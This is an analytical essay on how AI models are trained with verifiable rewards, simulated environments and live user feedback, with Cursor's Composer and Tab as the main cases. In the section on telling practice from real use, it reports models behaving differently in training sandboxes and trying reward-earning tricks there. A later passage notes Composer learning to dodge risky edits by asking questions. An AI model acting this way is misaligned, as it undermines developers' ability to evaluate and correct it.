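The time horizon also depends on how METR scores the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain.

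For the November report, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

### Transfer to unrelated work

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" of skills from tasks with a check on the results to tasks without one, though he gave no measurements. He said that any fundamental doubt he had was about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel. Even for these, he was almost certain that a reliable path exists.

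None of the experiments described above directly tested whether skills carry over to unrelated work. A direct test would take two copies of one base model, train one on mathematics alone, and compare both on something unrelated, such as drafting contracts or advising a patient. Chen and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, and Abdulsalam and colleagues tested circuit simplification after training on circuits. These experiments show that a model can extend a skill within a subject, but not that getting better at mathematics makes it better at legal work.

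METR's results can't show how far skills carry over from one kind of work to another, because METR tests finished models that have practised many kinds. Some developers already use AI graders to train models on office documents and design, where no program can fully judge the result. If a new model scores philosophical arguments better than the last one, the cause might be transfer from mathematics, direct training on graded essays or better pretraining. The weakness on judgement tasks is some evidence against complete transfer, but it isn't enough to tell how much transfer there has been.

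### What the new proofs add

The strongest evidence that AI can go beyond what people have written comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

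It followed six months of other results. OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Williams also mentions Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI but publicly announced hours after Alpöge's.

Language models have contributed proofs that no published text contained, so they can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. This answers one version of the objection that they merely imitate people. It doesn't show how much RLVR contributed, because the proofs also depended on pretraining, extensive computation during the search and, in Alpöge's case, a mathematician working with the model. The proofs are also built from definitions and methods that people developed, so they are compatible with the finding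 that reinforcement learning builds new procedures from parts that pretraining supplies.

Lean can provide a reliable reward in training, as it did for AlphaProof, and can catch errors while the model is working. Ordinary work often lacks both. Suppose a model writes each line of a proof correctly 99.999% of the time. Its chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake is about one in $10^{74}$. With a checker, it can find the line that fails and fix it before continuing, so errors don't build up. Pass@k doesn't measure this advantage because it treats each attempt as a single try.

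Williams suggests that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner may not find out that a caterer is unreliable until the day itself, when it is too late to try another. To plan a wedding well, a model would need to recognise a weak plan without a program to point out the fault. The proofs provide no evidence about whether training with a checker teaches a model to do this, because the checker was available throughout.

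Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt to write a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect its solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing fields. Mathematicians must now find out whether the proof contains either. Choosing what to research next takes similar judgement, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply there because success can take a long time to confirm.

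## What a training environment can copy and what it leaves out

In a training environment for software, a developer can copy a repository with a known bug into a thousand containers, let a model attempt the fix in each, and often have the test results within minutes. A researcher, by contrast, may need years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and by then cannot go back and try another from the same starting point. A company can launch a product for the first time only once. A barrister gets one trial, before one jury, and an appeal court may reverse the verdict two years later.

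### What resets make possible

Resetting the environment helps a developer work out why an attempt succeeded. When every attempt starts from the same files and request, differences in the results come from the model's actions and some luck, not from the difficulty of the task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. A new habit, such as reading the error log first, adds about five percentage points to both. To make that difference twice its standard error, a developer needs roughly

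$$n = \frac{2v}{0.025^2}$$

attempts with the habit and as many without it, where $v$ is the variance of a single outcome. If each attempt is at a different random task, $v$ is 0.25 and $n$ is 800. If the developer compares attempts at the same task, $v$ falls to 0.09 and $n$ to 288, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov similarly says that a developer can run 16 or 128 tries at one task in simulation, whereas a live user provides only one. His company, Fireworks, ran part of the training infrastructure for Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A failed practice run also uses little more than processor time, but trying out odd behaviour on live users gives some of them a bad product.

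Practice runs are harmless only because engineers isolate them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running each attempt in its own virtual machine. All internet traffic passes through a proxy that enforces rules on requests and removes sensitive information from them. Each computing cluster can start more than 500 machines a second. The system can also copy a running machine, including its memory, which Cursor uses to save long attempts partway through. A developer could also use these copies to return to the middle of a failed attempt and try a different next step. That would show where the attempt went wrong more precisely than a single reward at the end.

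### Replayable as well as verifiable

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that tasks for this kind of training must be "grindable" as well as reliably checkable. A task is grindable if many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

Patel's example is computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. The results are often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item was ordered. Yet models improved at this more slowly than at coding or mathematics. Patel thinks one underrated reason is that a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. He also mentions that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data, and that an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.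 Developers can build copies of popular sites for models to practise on, but when Patel wrote, this took a lot of work. He expected rapid progress once models could build accurate copies themselves.

Models have since improved a lot at computer use, at least on copied sites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts and responding to an email that arrives partway through. The team built its own versions of 31 websites, including email and banking sites, because live sites change their layouts and block bots. At release in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on an older version of the test, whose tasks typically take a person about two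 minutes.

Steel keeps a leaderboard of later results. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint a model reaches, even if it doesn't finish the task.

| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's team | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
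| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the team revised the tasks and grading in August and the developers used different settings. Speed has improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of the benchmark, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the company's previous model.

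The full-completion rate is much lower than the partial score because a task has about 27 checkpoints on average. A model that passed each one independently 95% of the time would complete only about 25% of such tasks ($0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$). The full-completion rate is usually what matters to someone who needs an expense claim filed.

These gains fit Patel's prediction, but they can't show how much came from practice on copied sites, since each new model also differs in its pretraining and much else. The benchmark's team also found that the models it tested at release had little trouble with clicking or coding, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Copying a website's buttons and menus more accurately would do little to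 fix these problems. The practice tasks would also need late messages, missing facts, and someone to ask.

There is also some evidence from live websites. Browser Use, which makes software for browser agents, reports in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on 100 tasks, at a cost of $5.81 per task. The tasks include searching, filling in forms and handling downloaded files. Because they differ from OSWorld's tasks, we can't use the two scores to judge whether copied sites are harder than real ones. The BU Bench result does show that a model can do a fair amount on sites that haven't been frozen for testing.

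Of Patel's examples, computer use is easier to reproduce in a training environment because developers can copy a website's software. Building a business and winning court cases, two of his other examples, depend on other people, as an election does. A model could practise submitting documents in a copy of a court's filing system, but it would learn very little about persuading the judge.

### How closely Cursor copies its own product

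Cursor is unusually well placed to make training resemble real use, because it controls the product its model will work in. Composer 2 trains with the same kinds of tools it will have in the editor, through the same *harness*, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Cursor runs a second copy of its own servers for training. Each virtual machine can hold a full development setup, including a browser. The internet proxy works without the special settings that programs often need, so the machine looks more like an ordinary computer.

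Cursor also tries to match the tasks. Its engineers took the problems for an internal test, CursorBench, from their own coding sessions. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks of software repair. The requests are also vaguer and shorter, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. In one example, an engineer complains in a couple of lines that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to find the cause by comparing the code with server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings.

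Composer 2 started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and scored 25 points higher than that model on CursorBench. It gained 14 points on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, both public benchmarks. Cursor ran all the tests. We would expect this pattern if practice helps most with similar work. But Composer 2 also had extra pretraining on code, and points on different tests aren't directly comparable, so the pattern is only suggestive.

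Cursor keeps some differences between training and real use on purpose. It sometimes makes the tools in training stricter about how the model fills in their settings, to teach it to be precise, and sometimes removes a tool. Internet access is also more restricted than on a programmer's own machine. These differences are fairly small compared with the one between a simulated user and a real one, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor consider the hardest to remove. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they say that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The user is also part of the environment, because they oversee the model and tell it what to do next. Cursor also updates Composer on live use, partly to avoid simulating users.

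### When a model can tell practice from real use

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor copies users' computers so closely because a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then behaves differently in training than in the product. He said that in the fake environment, the model may try tricks it has learned will earn more reward. He gave no figures for how common this is or how much it affects users.

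Cassano agreed when the interviewer asked whether the model was conscious of being in a fake environment, but a model doesn't need to be conscious to act differently there. Its actions depend on its context, so any detail that reliably marks the training environment can change what it does, such as an odd user name, an empty message history or a clock that always shows the same date.

Sandbox tests can mislead a developer by making a model look better or worse than it is in real use. Suppose a model rechecks its work in 90% of practice sessions but only 60% of real ones, because it has learned to associate rechecking with some detail of the sandbox. The tests would then make it look more careful than it is. A model might also cheat only in the sandbox, which would waste training and lower its measured quality without directly harming users.

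A developer could measure the first problem by running the same tasks with and without the suspicious detail and comparing how often the model rechecks its work. This method works only for details that someone has thought to remove. Cursor takes a broader precaution by testing each version of Composer with a fixed copy of the production system. That should catch differences caused by the tools or the servers, but not those that arise because there is no actual customer.

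### Simulated users

Developers can have another language model play the user. OSWorld 2.0 does this for tasks in which the files contain contradictions or lack something the agent needs. The simulated user has a limited set of facts about the task and answers questions using only those. This tests whether an agent stops to ask when it should, without requiring a person to be present for every run.

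A developer can reset a simulated user after each attempt, so the agent can retry the same conversation. Jackson and colleagues call research on simulated users promising, but say that simulating users unavoidably introduces modelling error. The agent learns what works on the simulated user, and this works on real people only to the extent that they react the same way.

OSWorld's simulated user is a good stand-in for someone who knows the missing invoice number and will supply it when asked. But many real users answer two hours later, misremember the number, or don't know what they want until they see a draft. An agent trained with a simulated user that never gets impatient could learn to ask far more questions than a busy person would answer. The agent also gets no practice at noticing when a user is wrong if the simulated user always has the right fact.

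*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system for running agents on long tasks. In its OSWorld tests, the same model, qwen3.7-plus, did the work, played the user and made any judgements that the scoring left to a model. The model may well understand its own phrasing better than a stranger's. Most of OSWorld's scoring doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but where it does, the judge may share the misunderstanding that caused an error. To measure the effect of simulating the user, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with real people and compare success rates. They would also need to check whether the agents that did best with simulated users did best with real ones.

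### Code that passes its tests and code that people accept

Even if a training environment copies a programmer's computer perfectly, its verifier is usually a set of tests. On a real project, the people responsible for the code, called *maintainers*, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. METR had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 changes written by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

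The 68% figure shows how much maintainers' decisions vary even on acceptable work. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because they did not fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed these faults. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the style problems, and does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. The newest model in the study was Claude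 Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The coding company Cognition has tried to build the maintainers' standard into an automatic test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided what would stop them from merging a solution. A solution that fails any of these blocking requirements scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and a language model judges the code on others. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't be testing for the bug.

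One task requires a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made printing every warning through the function a blocking requirement, so the solution failed. A test that checked only the program's current output would have accepted it.

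At the launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1 as using hidden tests along with the maintainers' criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the corresponding set in that version, after OpenAI told it to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for code that maintainers would merge. This is the kind of instruction METR had in mind, but OpenAI doesn't report a score without it. Cognition released version 2.0 in October. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has the best score in the company's comparison, 49.1%. We can't treat scores from different versions as a single trend.

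Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to check the particular change they are proposing, so the tests may reject another solution that works just as well. To address this, FrontierCode lets a language model adjust the tests to allow harmless differences, such as a different function name. The result is still a prediction of what a maintainer would do. The prediction can be good because the maintainers chose the criteria, but they chose them before seeing most of the solutions.

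Developers can use criteria like these as rewards in training. Composer 2's reward already covers coding style and communication as well as correctness. The gap METR found therefore depends partly on what developers choose to check. They can narrow it without leaving the sandbox, but they are limited by the work of writing the criteria down.

### The supply of environments

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. A training run needs far more tasks. Each training step for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 uses 1,568, and at 40 hours each, writing the tasks for one step would take one person about 31 years of full-time work. That is an upper estimate, because a test task needs more care than a practice task. Developers can also reuse tasks, though Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice.

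Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who writes that companies pay billions of dollars to people with doctorates, medical degrees and other expertise for questions, example answers and reasoning. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules for a computer.

Language models can produce tasks much more cheaply, as an agent did for DeepSeek-V3.2. The OSWorld team had less success when it asked a language model for task ideas. The proposals tended to have unrealistic files, string together unrelated steps, or overlook other valid solutions in ways that invited cheating. The team used them only for inspiration, and about 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of people it had trained. A 1.6-hour office task is probably harder to devise well than a self-contained exercise, and the team was using models from early 2026 or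 earlier.

Cassano said that Cursor buys nothing from the companies that sell environments, because GitHub is full of free, working software projects and a model can install whatever each one needs to run. Harder cases need other services running alongside the code, such as a working database for testing a change to its structure. Cassano thinks the specialist companies are useful for these cases. Dzhulgakov added that they also help the large labs, which have to cover many kinds of work, whereas a company with one product can train its model on a copy of that product.

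## Systems that have been trained on real use

A company can also train its model on the product itself rather than on a copy. Cursor did this first with a feature called Tab and described the method in September 2025. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab's model predicts what they will do next in the code. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

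### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer unwelcome suggestions. When the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next, it is best to show nothing. One solution is a second model that blocks suggestions people would probably reject. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had such a filter in 2022. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid making suggestions that users would probably reject.

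In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The same method works for any threshold $\tau$, with rewards of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to offer further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

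To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor follows its gradient with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model shows and $R$ is the reward. A rejected suggestion becomes less likely, and some of its probability goes to showing nothing. Unlike GRPO, Tab needs only one attempt in each situation, because it compares the reward with the zero reward for showing nothing.

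The formula holds only for suggestions that come from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new version to users before it can calculate the next update. A round took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, which is about 25 to 33 million requests if they arrive evenly through the day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Jackson and colleagues don't give the rates themselves. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the previous model, the new model would show 79 in the same situations, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Whatever the original rate, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. This suggests that the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers, but it is a narrower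 skill than writing better code.

### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer under the name "real-time RL". A cycle has five steps, according to Jackson and colleagues:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users who have selected Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
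3. The training program calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the next cycle begins.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Cursor has not published its full reward. Cassano told Sequoia Capital only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output.

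The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The reward is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient", because processors sit idle while Cursor waits for data from the latest version. In simulated training, new rollouts can start before the last update finishes.

The length of the cycle also limits which consequences the model can learn from. Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then arrive less often but be clearer, because the user would be judging finished work instead of a single edit. Cassano therefore expects to lengthen the cycle again after first shortening it. A bug that surfaces after three months would still be far too late for this type of loop.

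Cassano doesn't think real-time RL could create a model from scratch. People won't use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulated environments first, much as Patel's scheme relies on RLVR to make an agent good enough for paid work. Dzhulgakov called the live stage the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day be a larger part of training.

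### How large the gains are

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users, a design known as an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting values, the length of the test or the margins of error. If these are relative changes, a starting figure of 80% for edits that stayed in the code would rise to about 81.8%, and a starting figure of 10% for dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 9.7%.

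The gains from the next model look much larger. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. But the improvement can't all be attributed to simulated practice, because Composer 2 also had a new base model and extra pretraining. The measures also differ, since CursorBench consists of difficult tasks, while the A/B test covers ordinary requests, many of which both versions probably handle well.

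Live training helped Composer about as much as a good search tool did. In November 2025, Cursor let its agent search code by meaning as well as by exact words, and the agent's accuracy on a benchmark rose by 12.5%. In a live test, according to AI Engineer, a conference for developers, the tool raised the amount of code that users kept by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Removing the tool led to 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups.

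The search results also suggest a very rough conversion between benchmark gains and code kept. A relative gain of 12.5% on a benchmark went with 2.6% more code kept. At the same ratio, the 39% relative gain from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 would mean about 8% more code kept, or three to four times the effect of live training. This estimate is weak because it rests on one tool tested on a different benchmark, but it is a reason not to dismiss a 2% change in live use as trivial.

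Detecting such a small change takes a lot of traffic. If 80% of edits stay in the code, Cursor would need nearly 4,000 edits from each version before a relative gain of 2.28% reached twice its standard error. Cursor's users can supply that quickly, but a specialised product that makes 50 edits a week would need about three years to test two versions. Its model would also have difficulty learning from such a weak signal.

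### What Cursor and Cognition did next

Cursor trained its next release, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild the feature so that the original tests pass.

Cursor also has a way to correct single mistakes in long rollouts. If one call out of several hundred is to a tool that doesn't exist, the error hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This is a form of self-distillation, which Patel suggested for getting a week of real work back into the weights, but Cursor used it on practice rollouts. The announcement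 doesn't mention real-time RL, so it's unclear how much live training contributed to Composer 2.5.

In July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. It also describes reinforcement learning in environments that large groups of agents had built to engineers' specifications. Grok 4.5 learned from real use mostly through the developer records. Those sessions took place before it existed, so they show the consequences of other models' actions.

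SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build at the end of November but kept its agent harness. SpaceX, which develops general-purpose models, now owns the best-documented system for training a coding agent on live use. It may or may not apply that system to the main Grok models.

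Cognition has used feedback less directly. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cognition was training in environments, using about 100 times as much computing power as before. By March its score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro was 11% higher than its predecessor's. But when Cognition's staff used it, they found that it thought for too long and checked its work too often. It had also learned to search with terminal commands instead of the built-in tools. It solved tasks faster this way, but a user might have to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds.

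Cognition gave this unfinished model to a small group of users and planned to tune its behaviour using their feedback. Baronio and colleagues don't describe any automatic update from users' reactions. The case still shows that live use can reveal problems that a training environment without a user can't, such as annoyance at the requests for approval.

### Learning from what users write instead

When a programmer rejects a Tab suggestion, the reward shows only that the suggestion was unwelcome. Tencent's Echo system records what the programmer writes instead. Dong, Liang and colleagues (*Echo*, 2026) built it from real sessions in CodeBuddy, a code-completion tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use every day.

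A completion fills the gap between the code before the cursor and the code after it. Echo tracks both pieces as the file changes. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters either piece, Echo takes whatever is now in the gap as the answer the completion model should have given. That may be far more than the programmer wanted at the time, so a language model cuts it down to a single sensible suggestion. Further checks remove broken code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the completion model should have suggested anything. Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned the completion model to predict the remaining text. For every ten examples with code to predict, they included one where the right answer was to suggest nothing.

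Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own staff. When Dong and colleagues tried it on users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained on ordinary human data.

The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. This share may be a better measure of how much the model helps because, as with Tab, a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer or safer suggestions.

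Dong and colleagues attribute the five-month rise to successive improvements in how they extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed the training examples. The rise did not come from five months of learning on the job, since the main training set had a fixed size of 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the requests that CodeBuddy receives in a day. Further use could well produce further gains, because in a separate offline test on Python code, scores generally improved as they increased the training data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

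Echo also differs from reinforcement learning in its training target, which is the programmer's final code, whether or not the model's suggestion contributed to it. The model learns from real work, but mainly by imitating the person who did it. The final code gives the model much more information than a rejection would, as long as the code is good. Dong and colleagues warn that the code may be only a quick workaround.

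### Lyft's driver matching

The ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that learned from live outcomes in 2021, several years before Cursor did. The system chooses which driver to send to each rider, and it makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. Lyft's team published an account of it in 2024. Behdin and colleagues, who use it as a case study, describe it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to keep learning through reinforcement learning after release.

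Each match affects later ones because it moves a driver. Suppose a driver can take a $12 trip to a quiet suburb or a $10 trip to a railway station. If drivers usually earn another $8 in the hour after reaching the suburb and $15 after reaching the station, the station trip is worth more in total, $25 against $20. But if a concert is about to end in the suburb, the suburb trip may become the better choice. Lyft's system keeps updating its estimates of these future earnings from the results of its matches, so it can respond to a concert's effect on demand without having data about the concert itself.

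Lyft compared the algorithms using *switchback* tests, which alternate between the old and new algorithms over time, so that at any moment the riders and drivers who affect one another all use the same one. An ordinary A/B test would give misleading results. If half the riders in a city used the new algorithm and it sent them the best-placed drivers, the other half would wait longer, and the new algorithm would look better than it was. Lyft's team wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and ran extensive switchback tests before the global launch.

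Lyft reported that drivers completed millions more rides a year, which brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Riders also waited less. If there were 300 million matches a year, $30 million would be ten cents per match. As with Composer, a small improvement in each decision is valuable because there are so many decisions.

Lyft's problem suits this type of learning better than most office work. Rides end within minutes or hours, and a completed ride is a fairly clear success. The system chooses from a limited set of drivers, while a language model can write almost anything. Lyft's results are good evidence that a deployed system can benefit from continued learning, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model could learn a lawyer's job this way.

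### What larger developers have documented

In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called Cursor's approach unusual. They wrote that most other language model providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. This is one company's description of its competitors, and it is more than a year old.

Larger developers have since documented some use of deployment data. DeepSeek rebuilds employees' and partners' failed sessions as training environments, and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on records of Cursor's users. In both cases experience with one model helps to train a later one, but neither practice is production reinforcement learning.

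Production reinforcement learning is hard to detect from outside a company. If a model behaves differently this week, the developer may have changed its instructions or sent some requests to another model. Frequent releases aren't proof either, since they can all come from one long training run in simulated environments. An account like Cursor's is stronger evidence because it explains how user reactions become rewards and how soon the new weights reach users.

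### How much of the learning is the system's own?

These systems all depend on people, but not for the same things.

| System | What it learns from | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Whether users accept its suggestions | A new version every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer 1.5 | How users respond to its work | A new version about every five hours, if it passes tests |
| Lyft's matching | The results of its matches | Continual updates to its value estimates |
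| Echo | The code that users leave in the file | Engineers retrain the model |

Engineers choose the reward for Tab and Composer, but that alone doesn't disqualify them, because in Sutton's account the agent doesn't choose its reward either. It receives reward as part of its experience. Because training happens in batches, no single user's reaction has much effect. That is a serious drawback for a user who wants the model to learn their own way of working, but the model can still learn what works for users in general.

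Control over when and how a system changes matters more, as Behdin and colleagues argue. Cursor's engineers have given up part of that control, because the cycle runs whether or not anyone has noticed a drop in performance, and users' reactions determine which behaviour becomes more likely. The tests in the fourth step can block an update, but they don't determine what the model learns from it. The engineers still intervene when the reward is faulty, as they did when Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

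Tab and Composer therefore meet the first, third and fourth of the five conditions for learning from consequences, because their own actions produce the data, their weights change, and this happens where people use them. The second condition is less clear, because accepting a suggestion is a judgement that a programmer may make before running the code. Whether an edit stays in the code is closer to a real outcome.

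Neither system fully meets the fifth condition, that learning should go on without a set end. Cursor can repeat the cycle for as long as it has users, but it also replaces its models. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 rather than from Composer 1.5, whose weights had been improved by training on users' reactions. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor can reuse old sessions as training data or build new environments from them, but the weight changes from live training are lost when it starts again from another model.

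## Can a model learn from one user's experience?

Cursor improves its models by pooling the reactions of very many programmers. Khurram Javed of Oak Lab accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital interview with him and Sutton, he said he would want to teach his own copy of a model something specific, not "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Most work also produces a single stream of data, so there is nothing to pool. Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that no deployed model has yet learned different things for different users. A session can teach a person a lot without containing enough data to train a model.

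### How much one person can supply

Suppose that half of an agent's edits stay in the user's code, and that a new version improves this by 2.28%, the relative gain Cursor measured for Composer. The share rises from 50% to 51.14%, a difference of $\delta = 0.0114$. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.0114^2} \approx 30{,}000$$

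edits from each version. (The earlier estimate of nearly 4,000 assumed a starting rate of 80% and a looser test.) A programmer whose agent makes 40 edits on each of 250 working days a year would need six years to compare two versions.

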